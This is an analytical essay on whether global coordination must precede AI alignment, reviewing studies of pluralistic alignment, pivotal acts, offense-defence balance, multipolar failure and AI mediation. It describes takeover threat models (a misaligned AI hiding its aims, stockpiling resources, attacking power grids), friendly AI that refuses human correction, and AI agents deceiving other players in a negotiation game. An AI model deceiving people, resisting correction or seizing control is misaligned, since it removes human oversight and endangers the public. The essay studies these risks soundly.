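In a computer simulation, the constitution remained stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people acting in good faith held three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee. A real country would find it hard to fill a committee that way. Beltoft and colleagues also admit that somebody has to design the procedure before any procedure exists to authorise them. This is tolerable in a country with an elected parliament, but harder to accept for humanity as a whole, which has none.

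AI companies have tried simple ways of consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic gathered principles from a thousand people and reduced them to 75, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a model trained on the public's principles performed as well as the original and was less biased. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about a thousand people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's written rules. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt, and turned some down.

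### Training a model on disagreement

Developers can also train a model directly on the ratings of people who disagree. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to questions involving gender. Each person judged five answers for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85 per cent of cases.

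The researchers then trained seven fairly small models on ratings from different groups. Women's ratings produced less toxic models than men's, and liberals' ratings produced models with more emotional awareness than conservatives'. The differences were only 3 to 5 percentage points, but they appeared across the seven models. Whoever chooses the raters therefore influences the model's values, at least to a small extent.

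Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority's verdict, and about six times as much as training only on answers that all raters agreed on, which was the least effective method. But averaging the ratings worked nearly as well as keeping them all, so the benefit may come more from recording how strongly people felt than from representing each person. The researchers also chose lower toxicity as the goal, and an AI model scored the results. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train a model without consensus, but it does not show that the result is fair to everyone who took part.

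*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) found that part of the difficulty comes from the similarity of AI models rather than from disagreement among people. The study surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which answers they preferred to everyday requests. The English answers of 21 leading models matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences, because nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Ordinary training did little to change this, because people choose between answers from existing models, and someone with traditional values may find none that suits them.

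To remedy this, the researchers asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values". Models trained on these more varied answers beat their original versions in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons on whichever values the researchers were targeting. Models trained on the usual answers had done little better than chance. An AI judge, rather than the people surveyed, chose the preferred answers and marked the results, so these numbers measure whether a model can learn a set of values, not whether its users would be happier.

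Many disagreements do not need to be settled if a model can learn different values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two grieving people, one who wants religious comfort and one who wants a secular reply. An AI can give each of them what they want. But it cannot do this when a single decision applies to both, such as how closely AI may monitor the public.

Sometimes no answer to a question can satisfy everyone. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) reports what participants in OpenAI's survey wanted from answers to 986 contested questions. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each question. This list predicted people's rankings of answers about as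 well as the full list, but the researchers acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

### What people would want on reflection

All these methods start from what people want now. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". The superintelligence would act on those wishes only where they converge.

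In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has not helped him. Some moral and political disagreements may likewise depend on mistakes that people would correct if they knew more.

Convergence in this proposal depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

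One objection is that people might go on disagreeing however much they learned. Another is that somebody would have to choose how the AI extrapolates people's wishes, and that choice could favour some values over others. The "category mistake" essay adds that people could not check the answer, so they would have to trust that the AI was already aligned. This last objection damages the proposal, but it hardly supports the view that agreement comes first, because the technical work would have to be done before the AI could find out what people agree on. Yudkowsky also put the technical work first, and compared arguing about the AI's goals before solving the technical problem to planning the victory party before the revolution.

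If an aligned AI is one that pursues goals society has agreed on, the aims reading is true by definition. If an aligned AI only has to respect a few prohibitions that nearly everyone accepts, some agreement is still necessary, but much of it already exists. If an aligned AI is one that does what its operator intends, people don't have to settle their differences first. Whether coordination is a prerequisite is then still an open question, and the answer depends on whether competition leaves developers enough time to learn how to build such an AI.

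## If a way to align AI existed, would human agreement still be needed?

If a laboratory published a method that made any AI system do what its operators intend, nobody would have to race to discover one, and researchers could leave the argument about humanity's values to other people. But some developers might not use the method, and AI that obeyed its operators might still bring about a catastrophe. The first worry is behind the adoption reading, and the second is behind the aftermath reading.

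A few researchers think such a method is close or already here. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The article nonetheless says some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

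### The argument that alignment is not enough

*Is AI Alignment Enough?* sets an undemanding standard, which it borrows from Yudkowsky. An AI able to perform some world-changing feat of engineering counts as aligned if each such feat carries less than a 50 per cent chance of killing a billion people. "Human alignment" means that humanity will not build an AI capable of causing a disaster on that scale unless somebody can prove beforehand that it is aligned, and unless it can do something worth the risk. The argument then runs as follows:

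1. An AI this powerful is misaligned by default if its developers take no interest in alignment.
2. Some laboratories are building the most powerful AI they can without any such interest, and nobody is stopping them.
3. The discovery of an alignment method would not stop them either, so somebody would still build a misaligned AI.
4. Only human alignment, whether by persuasion or by force, can prevent this. It is therefore necessary.
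5. If humanity were aligned, nobody would build a dangerous AI until somebody could prove it safe, which might be never. Human alignment is therefore sufficient.

The fifth step is true almost by definition. If humanity never builds a dangerous AI without proof that it is safe, no such AI will cause a disaster unless the proof is wrong. But knowing this does not make anyone wait for proof before building one.

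The standard is also too weak to keep people alive for long. An AI with a 49 per cent chance of disaster per feat has only about a 13 per cent chance of completing three feats without disaster. For AI that runs all the time, the post proposes a limit of 1 per cent a year, which it calls arbitrary. At that limit, the chance of disaster over fifty years is roughly 40 per cent. Human alignment in this sense would achieve the post's goal, but humanity could still die out while meeting the standard.

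The argument that human agreement would still be needed depends on the assumptions that careless laboratories would ignore a finished method, that nobody could stop the AI they built, and that any way of restraining these laboratories counts as human alignment. All three are open to question.

### Is a pivotal act a kind of coordination?

Yudkowsky's answer to the careless laboratory is a pivotal act, a single action by a powerful AI that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The usual example is ordering the AI to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. Yudkowsky uses this example to illustrate how powerful the AI would have to be, and does not recommend it. In the comments on *Is AI Alignment Enough?*, its author explains that acting by force is appealing because the first laboratory with an aligned superintelligence might have about six months before another built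 an unaligned one, which is probably too little time to persuade the whole world of anything.

The post counts a pivotal act as human alignment achieved "by force rather than with persuasion". This is a very loose use of "alignment". If one company's AI destroyed its rivals' chips overnight, the rivals would have been defeated without agreeing to anything.

An arrangement can use force and still count as coordination. A regulator that fines developers for racing uses force, and this is a standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. The developers can accept the regulator in advance because they all prefer the result, and the public can replace the regulator later. A pivotal act is different because only the people who order it consent to it.

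If pivotal acts count, the claim that human alignment is necessary becomes very hard to refute, because humanity is then aligned whenever it is not building dangerous AI, whatever the reason. Humanity would be aligned if the alignment method were so cheap that every laboratory adopted it without being asked, or if one laboratory disabled all the others. It would even be aligned if an earthquake flattened the world's chip factories, for as long as the shortage lasted. The claim could fail only if powerful AI turned out to be safe without anybody trying, which the first premise rules out, or if a careless laboratory built a misaligned AI and somebody stopped it in time.

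The wide definition also includes a kind of coordination that would have to come after alignment, because a laboratory cannot safely tell its AI to disable every rival until the AI does what it is told. *Is AI Alignment Enough?* accepts this order, since it allows that aligned AI might help bring about human alignment. Anyone who thinks coordination must come first therefore has to exclude pivotal acts from the definition. Under the ordinary meaning of "coordination", a successful pivotal act would be a counterexample, because it would make the world safe from careless developers without their agreement.

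A pivotal act would be an unattractive alternative to agreement. A laboratory known to be planning one gives its rivals a reason to race and to fear for their own safety. It also has to be sure that its AI is aligned before giving it such a dangerous order. A commenter on Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that people use "pivotal act" to mean either taking control of the world forever or preventing any other AI from doing so in the foreseeable future. The second might be much easier. A company could even attempt it by showing governments what its AI can do and asking them to regulate everyone, but that would still rely on governments coordinating.

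*Is AI Alignment Enough?*, a post by a writer born in the former Soviet Union, also expresses unease about force. It warns that uniting humanity at the necessary speed could easily turn out worse than extinction, and that people might come to hate AI safety as many Eastern Europeans hate communism.

### Would every developer use the method?

Suppose ten developers can build dangerous AI and each uses the alignment method with a probability of 0.95. The chance that all ten use it is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 60 per cent. So although each developer is very likely to be careful, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is not. The chance that everyone uses the method depends heavily on the number of developers:

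| Developers | Each uses it with probability 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

This calculation assumes that the developers decide independently. If all ten did whatever one regulator required, and the regulator had a 95 per cent chance of requiring the method, the chance that all ten used it would be 95 per cent rather than 60. Coordination can therefore help even if it makes no single developer more careful.

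The number of developers will probably grow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls about threefold each year. At that rate, developers would need only 1/243 as much after five years. If three companies can afford to train a dangerous system today, fifty might be able to before long, and an agreement among the original three would then leave out the other 47.

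A developer would seem to have little reason to refuse an alignment method that works. A misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, and a company that had spent heavily on solving alignment would want to use the solution. This is a good argument against premise 3 if the method is free and the danger is obvious. Even a laboratory with no interest in researching alignment might use a finished method.

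The argument is weaker if the method is expensive or the danger seems remote. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger imagines a developer who can make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer's own life is only one of the eight billion at risk. Krueger therefore calls existential risk an externality.

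Developers could also use the method carelessly. One proposed remedy is a high-assurance safety case, a structured, auditable argument that a company's AI is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that such a case might have to show a total risk below 0.25 per cent over the company's lifetime, and says companies are unlikely to produce one. If ten companies did so with risks right at that limit, their combined risk would be about 2.5 per cent. Someone would have to decide whether that was acceptable, and no single company could decide for the rest.

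### Could aligned systems stop a stray one?

This matters most if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that aligned AI systems could stop nine out of ten misaligned ones before they did serious damage. Each of the ten developers would then have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, rather than 5 per cent, and the chance of avoiding one would rise from 60 to 95 per cent. In this example, the defence reduces the risk more than raising the probability that each developer uses the method to 0.99.

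Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, examine whether such a defence is possible. They describe two ways a misaligned AI might attack. It might make itself indispensable to the economy and the armed forces, hide its aims and build up resources for a decisive strike. Or it might try a sudden attack from inside the laboratory, with cyberattacks on power grids and banks. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months may attack suddenly rather than wait to grow stronger, because it would prefer a poor chance of success to none. This would help the defenders, who would face some misaligned AIs before they became stronger.

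A defensive AI is at a disadvantage, though, because it does what its operators intend and they must obey the law. A security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but would have few legal powers beyond them. An AI working for the police could act only after somebody had broken the law, and only in its own country. An army's AI could act abroad, but might start a war. Meanwhile, the attacker can break into servers anywhere and hire people with stolen money. But the defenders can spend money openly, work with the authorities and count on some public trust. Barten and Martin think the legal limits are hard to relax, because citizens have good reasons to fear a powerful AI that may ignore the law.

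Security also depends on how many layers of defence an attacker must get past and how many routes they can try. A common approach is to use several imperfect layers. If each of four layers stops 70 per cent of attacks, fewer than 1 per cent get through all four, provided the layers fail independently. But suppose there are five separate routes to a takeover, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and the defenders have a 95 per cent chance of holding each one. An attacker who can try all five then has about a 23 per cent chance of succeeding on at least one.

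The case for a pivotal act depends on attack being easier than defence, since otherwise building defences makes at least as much sense. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* adds that showing people could defend themselves against one kind of attack, such as microscopic machines, would not settle which is easier, because a misaligned superintelligence would then use another.

Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic. His *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) argues that good AI systems, even powerful ones, would often fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, the good systems may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them do what is needed. Better cybersecurity and more resilient societies seem unlikely to fix this. The remaining options are drastic: forcibly preventing anyone from building such AI, building a massive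 defence system, or relying on friendly AI that does not let humans correct it. The last option would give up the obedience that most people want from an aligned AI.

In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, Herd argues that defences of this sort might work against AI of roughly human ability and could make the world safer for months or years, but would not hold against a superintelligence that can invent and plan far better than people. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance is uncertain, and there are no historical cases to go on.

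The assumption that one failure is enough might be true, but the argument in *Is AI Alignment Enough?* works only if it is certain. If defence works, others can contain the danger from a careless developer, and full agreement isn't necessary. Some agreement would still help a great deal, because a defensive AI can't pursue an attacker across a border unless the country on the other side allows it.

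### What if every AI obeys?

If Casper's comparison with nuclear weapons is right, AI would remain dangerous even if every developer used the method and it worked. Nuclear weapons already work as intended, so better engineering can't remove the threat they pose.

Casper thinks transformative AI must either come under the control of one coalition or spread to many people, and that spread is more likely. Nuclear weapons could have let one country control the world in the 1940s, but no country took control. Once powerful AI has spread, some of its developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. Judging by the history of wars and engineering disasters, Casper thinks it very unlikely that the people who trigger an AI catastrophe will have been following the best safety practices of their day.

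This is a good reason to get people to follow the best practices, but not to stop improving them. The people who follow them may cause few disasters because the practices work. Similarly, most people who die of measles are unvaccinated, but that doesn't mean inventing the vaccine was a mistake.

Casper's nuclear comparison does establish the narrower point that the danger from an obedient AI comes from whoever commands it, not from the machine, so it matters a great deal who that is. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger argues that if AI obeys its developers, a few companies gain extreme power. If it obeys its users, the result might look a little like anarchy, though Krueger allows that people might adapt if the change were smooth enough.

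Herd's main worry in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is that too many people would control powerful AI. Herd expects that, without a pivotal act, a growing number of people would have obedient AI systems that can improve themselves. The risk would grow with the number of owners, much as the risk in adoption grows with the number of developers, but here someone would cause the catastrophe by choice rather than by mistake. If each owner had a 0.1 per cent chance of deciding to cause a catastrophe in a given year, ten owners would bring a risk of about 1 per cent a year, and a thousand would bring 63 per cent. Barten and Martin note that some people may even want their AI to take over because they sincerely believe it would govern better.

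Herd concludes that the only workable long-term strategies are probably nonproliferation (keeping such AI out of most people's hands) or a benevolent takeover. This conclusion depends on how dangerous the early systems are. If they can't improve themselves quickly, there may be time to build defences and write laws before a thousand people own AI that could end the world.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk that somebody will use AI to cause a catastrophe, because an AI that reliably follows instructions is more useful to anyone, including a terrorist. They think alignment methods without this effect are possible in principle. To limit misuse, they recommend making models harder to manipulate, controlling what AI systems can do and, above all, good governance.

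Keeping AI in a few hands reduces these risks but creates others. In *Alignment Is Not All You Need*, Adam Jones worries about what happens to everyone who does not own the AI. Factory owners still needed workers during the industrial revolution because machines made those workers more productive. The owners of AI that can do every job would not need workers. Strikes would then achieve nothing, and a government that drew its income from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Countries that depend on oil income often have bad governments for a similar reason.

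A universal basic income is the usual answer, but the people who received it would have little leverage if the owners of the AI later decided to stop paying. It would also have to cross borders, and while Americans might agree to share the proceeds of AI with one another, they are much harder to imagine sharing with Russia and China. All of this could happen without killing anybody, so it may not be a catastrophe in the sense that Carlsmith or Yudkowsky has in mind. But even after technical success, people would still have to reach a political bargain, and most of them would be in a better position to negotiate it while the economy still depends on their work.

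Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a disaster with no single culprit. Companies start to use software that manages their staff and money, and those that automate less fall behind. Soon the highly automated companies trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch calls a "production web". They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can easily prove in court that they do harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, everyone depends on the companies, which gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

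Critch tells the story three times, changing who does what. In one version software replaces the managers first, and in another it replaces the engineers first. Banks either fail to keep up or automate as well. The ending is the same every time because the competition between companies does not depend on any particular company. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If you distract one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so changing the whole group's mind can be easier than stopping one person. The equivalent for AI would be to reduce the pressure to compete, in addition to giving each system a strong aversion to harming humanity. Critch calls both kinds of intervention "arguably necessary".

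The story is less clearly about obedient AI than it first appears. The companies' real aims are an opaque product of their training, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people. That is a failure of alignment, since a company that did what its shareholders wanted would presumably stop before they ran out of oxygen.

But suppose that each company does obey its shareholders. A company that cuts back alone loses its market to the others and saves hardly any oxygen, so every group of shareholders might prefer that all the companies cut back and still tell its own to carry on. This is an ordinary coordination problem, and obedient AI would help each company carry on more efficiently. This outcome is less likely if the shareholders can see the disaster coming and have AI good enough to help them negotiate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also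 warns that well-aligned systems can cause harm through their interactions with other systems and institutions, and concludes that alignment should complement political measures, not replace them.

### Never build it, or do two hard things

If so much depends on institutions, it might seem that people should stop working on alignment and work on institutions instead. Byrnes, the commenter who compared AI safety with virology, objects to this in a reply to Casper's essay. Without a solution to alignment, Byrnes writes, people would eventually have a recipe for "summoning more and more powerful demons" that do not care whether humans live or die. More and more people would get hold of the recipe, and using it would be very profitable, as slave labour is until the slaves revolt. That leaves Byrnes's two routes to survival:

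- (A) never build superintelligence, or
- (B) develop practices good enough to prevent it from causing extinction, *and* (C) make sure that the relevant people follow them.

Byrnes expects A, B and C all to be very hard. Restraint is necessary for safety on either route, but it does not have to come before alignment, because people can work on B and C at the same time.

Byrnes wants the same division of labour in virology. By Byrnes's account, the Wuhan Institute of Virology still uses biosafety level 2 laboratories, rather than sealed level 4 ones, to study viruses that might cause a pandemic. One group should develop level 4 laboratories that are as cheap and easy to use as possible, a second should press scientists to use them, a third should argue against doing the riskiest research at all, and a fourth should stop terrorists from starting a pandemic.

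The first group's work makes the second group's easier, because scientists are more likely to use a laboratory that is cheap and convenient. Similarly, developers are more likely to use an alignment method that adds little expense or work.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of never building superintelligence. If it does build it, there is a 50 per cent chance that adequate practices exist and, if they do, a 40 per cent chance that the relevant people follow them. The chance of survival is then 10 per cent plus 90 per cent of 20 per cent, or 28 per cent. Ensuring that the practices exist raises it to 46 per cent, ensuring that people follow any that exist raises it to 55 per cent, and ensuring both raises it to 100 per cent.

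Casper answered that alignment solutions are worth having but get more attention from the leading companies than their usefulness warrants. Progress on alignment also brings powerful AI closer and makes misuse worse. Much of the remaining disagreement is about B. If Casper is right that existing methods are probably good enough, nearly all the remaining work is on C. Byrnes expects future AI to be so different from today's that it will be much harder to align.

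A more hopeful view is that complete success in either technical alignment or governance would mostly be enough by itself. If researchers had a perfect technical solution, they could build an AI that wanted what was best for humanity. If governments were competent enough to stop everyone from building dangerous AI, they could presumably deal with many other problems too.

The technical half of this argument assumes that the researchers would be in charge and would turn down almost unlimited power. The Manhattan Project physicists built a working bomb, but they did not decide how governments used it. The researchers' AI would also have to be strong enough to stop everyone else's, which would again be a pivotal act. The meaning of "alignment" has also shifted, without acknowledgment, from doing what an operator intends to doing what is good for humanity.

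The political half assumes that a ban can last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a long halt and explains why it would be fragile. Suppose a treaty limits every developer to a thousandth of the computing needed to train a dangerous system today. If the amount needed falls to a third each year, a developer could train one within the limit in a little over six years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research that makes training more efficient. Progress is sometimes much faster than average, so the limit might fail with little warning. A secret data centre could also undermine the treaty. Because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, the paper recommends setting conservative limits and starting early.

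This counts heavily against a permanent ban, though it doesn't make a ban useless. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and a permanent ban would have to last much longer. If researchers have learned to align AI by the time a ban collapses, and developers are willing to use what they have learned, the collapse may do little harm. Otherwise, the ban will only have postponed the danger, and by then many more people may be able to afford to build the banned AI.

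## Could advanced AI solve the coordination problem for us?

Perhaps people should align AI first and then have it do much of the work of coordination. The commenter who told Casper that people can solve most coordination problems by being smarter also thought that powerful AI would completely change the prospects for global coordination once people could control or align it. The internet and the spread of democracy have already forced governments to change how they operate. The commenter expected much smarter systems to force similar changes within a few decades.

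Casper suspected that this view depends on ordinary institutions losing control to a small regime, and warned that people could easily use it to justify harmful actions. The commenter denied wanting any of this and said that greater intelligence could let people solve coordination problems more honestly and with less harm than in the past, but did not expect this to happen in practice.

The argument assumes that somebody has already aligned a powerful AI, and the commenter accepts that humans would no longer play a part if nobody did. A superintelligent peacemaker therefore cannot slow the race to build it. It might still persuade careless developers to adopt an alignment method, or keep the peace among the owners of obedient AI. But if AI is to give researchers more time to discover such a method, it has to be weaker AI that exists before the dangerous systems.

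Whether AI could help also depends on why people fail to agree. Better information could be enough for developers in a stag hunt, but not for those in a prisoner's dilemma. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction: an algorithm can match people to tasks by skill, but they still need a reason to do the work. In a prisoner's dilemma, AI would have to change what developers gain by racing, or help them set up an arrangement that does.

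### How AI could help rivals agree

Suppose two states are negotiating limits on AI. One mainly objects to foreign inspectors, and the other to a cap on its computing power. Both might prefer a deal that treats them differently, with a tighter cap for the first and more inspectors for the second. But neither wants to reveal what it cares about most, in case the other demands more in return for conceding it.

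The research organisation Forethought describes a way round this in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Each side confides in its own AI delegate. The delegates negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which receives private information from both sides without passing it on and searches for deals both would accept.

The parties may still lie to the mediator. Suppose a seller would accept 40 and a buyer would pay 60, so they could make a deal. If the seller claims to need at least 55 and the buyer claims to be willing to pay at most 45, each hoping for a better price, the mediator will find no deal. Forethought acknowledges that no mediator can entirely remove the incentive to lie without giving up many good deals, and hopes for a system in which lying rarely benefits the liar.

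AI might also check whether the parties are keeping an agreement. An inspector checking whether a laboratory is obeying a limit may also learn its trade secrets. In Forethought's design, both sides hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through all of the laboratory's data, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and reports its answers and how confident it is that it wasn't deceived. The operators then delete the data from its servers. Forethought considers this one of the harder tools to build, because it would have to be very reliable, and a laboratory might show the auditor fake records.

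Two developers in a prisoner's dilemma could make their promises not to race more credible by each depositing money with a third party and forfeiting it if they raced. The forfeit would work like a regulator's fine. An AI that could reliably detect racing and release the deposits would make this arrangement cheap to run. But the arrangement would still need a third party able to hold the money, which is much easier to find for two companies under one government than for two superpowers.

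AI agents can make binding commitments in ways that people can't. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* mentions cryptographic proofs of the code an agent is running, and complete logs of what it does. A company's directors can't prove what they will decide next year, but they could hand the decision to an AI whose code their rivals have inspected. The promise would be credible only if the directors couldn't switch the AI off. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI negotiators might instead commit themselves to values, which would cover situations that the drafters of a contract hadn't foreseen. It leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

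Forecasting could help rivals see what they are racing towards. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that two states' expectations might converge if both trusted the same forecasting system because of its track record. If both became more afraid of losing control of AI, their prisoner's dilemma could turn into a stag hunt. A forecast could also do harm, for instance by showing two states that they are nearly level in the race.

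Finally, AI could advise leaders during a crisis, when they have little time to understand what is happening. It could also examine a draft treaty for loopholes and predict how each party would exploit them. Forethought calls this second kind of tool "charter tech" and notes that people could also use it to find loopholes to exploit.

### What experiments have found

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built and named after a philosopher of public debate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted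 rankings as in an election. The members then vote on the leading drafts and criticise the winner, which the system revises.

In experiments published in 2024, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine produced its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. Its first drafts gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight, but the versions revised after participants' criticisms gave them too much. Tessler and colleagues contrast the method with the reform of the American system for allocating kidneys, in which patients and experts took 20 years to agree on a new formula. This comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because endorsing a paragraph about the voting age does not commit participants to a policy.

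Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a more hostile situation. They had 164 people play an online seller, while an AI played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. Each side had left the other a bad review. The two argued over a refund, the reviews and an apology, and either could walk away. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none.

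| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Human | 50 | 58% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But the AI mediator did calm the sellers. After it intervened, the negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators had no significant effect. The AI also proposed trade-offs at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. Where the two sides cared about different things, disputes seemed to produce more valuable results with an AI mediator than with a human one, though the evidence for this was borderline.

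Another AI model measured the emotions, and its scores matched human judgements moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness. The mediators could also see how much each side cared about each issue, which rival states would try hard to hide. But the mediator's messages came from GPT-5, which is no longer among the strongest models, and a newer one might settle more disputes.

If AI delegates negotiated for states, their honesty would matter as much as their skill. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) compared people with AI agents in a game of conquest where players could make and break pacts. The people made simpler deals than the AI agents and kept them less often. But the AI agents deceived other players at significant rates, so a state would have reason to be wary of a rival's delegate.

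### Could AI replace failing politics?

A bolder argument for letting AI take over starts from the risk of nuclear war. If that risk never falls, an accident or a reckless leader will sooner or later start a war. Trade and democracy seemed to be reducing the risk after the Cold War, but much of that progress was lost within ten years. A superhuman AI could devise better policies than any politician and predict their results. Because it would not be human, it would not favour any nation or class, and countries that followed its advice would do so well that others would copy them. On this argument, people's failure to align with one another is the most dangerous alignment problem, and AI is the most promising solution.

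One reply is that AI is probably more dangerous than nuclear war, so a pause for alignment research would be worth another decade of nuclear risk. Whether it would be depends on the probabilities. Suppose AI built today has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, ten years of research would halve that, and a safe AI would end the nuclear danger. Building now gives an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Waiting gives about 86 per cent if the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, but only about 74 per cent if it is 2 per cent a year. The case for hurrying therefore holds only if the nuclear risk is high or the pause would achieve little.

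The claim that AI would be impartial is weaker still. An AI that does what its operators intend serves its operators' interests. Russia would have little reason to accept the political advice of an American company's AI. If following such advice gave one country a decisive advantage, its rivals might prefer to fight before they fell too far behind, so using AI to avoid nuclear war could make it more likely.

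Handing over power to AI might not be permanent either. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues for keeping human institutions because AI systems might later return decisions to people. A country that had closed its parliament would be poorly prepared to take those decisions back.

### Bargaining between obedient machines

Even excellent AI negotiators might fail to agree. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) argues that aligning AI systems with their developers does not remove this danger, and that developers cannot safely leave the systems to solve it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments came close to total nuclear war, though both would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe. Torges thinks making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed a peaceful result.

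Suppose two obedient AI systems are dividing some territory. One deal is worth 9 to system A's owner and 3 to system B's. Another is worth 5 to each. System A considers the deal with the greatest total fair, so it insists on the first. System B considers an equal split fair, so it insists on the second. If neither gives way, both owners get nothing, although either deal would have been better for both.

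System B's owner has a reason to make it refuse an offer of 3, even though refusing leaves it with nothing. If B were known to accept anything, A could offer it next to nothing. The systems can't avoid this problem by first agreeing on what "fair" means, because that choice determines which deal they reach. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down".

The systems may also disagree about facts. Suppose A threatens to start a war unless B makes a concession, and B would lose 100 units of value in the war but only 10 by conceding. B should concede if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the threat is real. If the threat is real but B puts the chance at 5 per cent, B will refuse and there will be a war. More intelligence might not correct B's estimate, since there may be too little evidence about how A behaves in a situation that has never arisen.

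Systems trained separately are more likely to clash in these ways. Torges compares them to people from different cultures playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies have also found less cooperation between cultures than within them, but Torges considers this weak evidence because players may simply have distrusted strangers.

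Developers may be better placed to agree on a rule than the smarter systems they build, because they know less. Before training, neither developer can tell whether it will end up in A's position or B's. If each is equally likely, the unequal deal is worth 6 on average and the equal one 5, so both developers prefer a rule that picks the unequal deal, but they no longer agree once they know which position each holds.

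Developers could train their systems to use compatible ideas of fairness, or build one system together. Torges expects an agreement on compatibility to need little enforcement, since a developer that abandoned it would only make its own system more likely to clash with others. Developers could also test their systems against each other before releasing them. If one developer is far ahead, the others can adapt to its choices. In a close race, each may commit to its choices before seeing the others'.

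This is a good argument for settling some things before handing negotiations to AI, but a less convincing one that catastrophe is likely. People with different ideas of fairness make deals every day, and a failed negotiation can usually resume. The danger is greatest if the AI systems have made commitments they can't revoke, or control weapons that could kill everyone who might resume the talks.

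### Too late, untrusted or in the wrong hands

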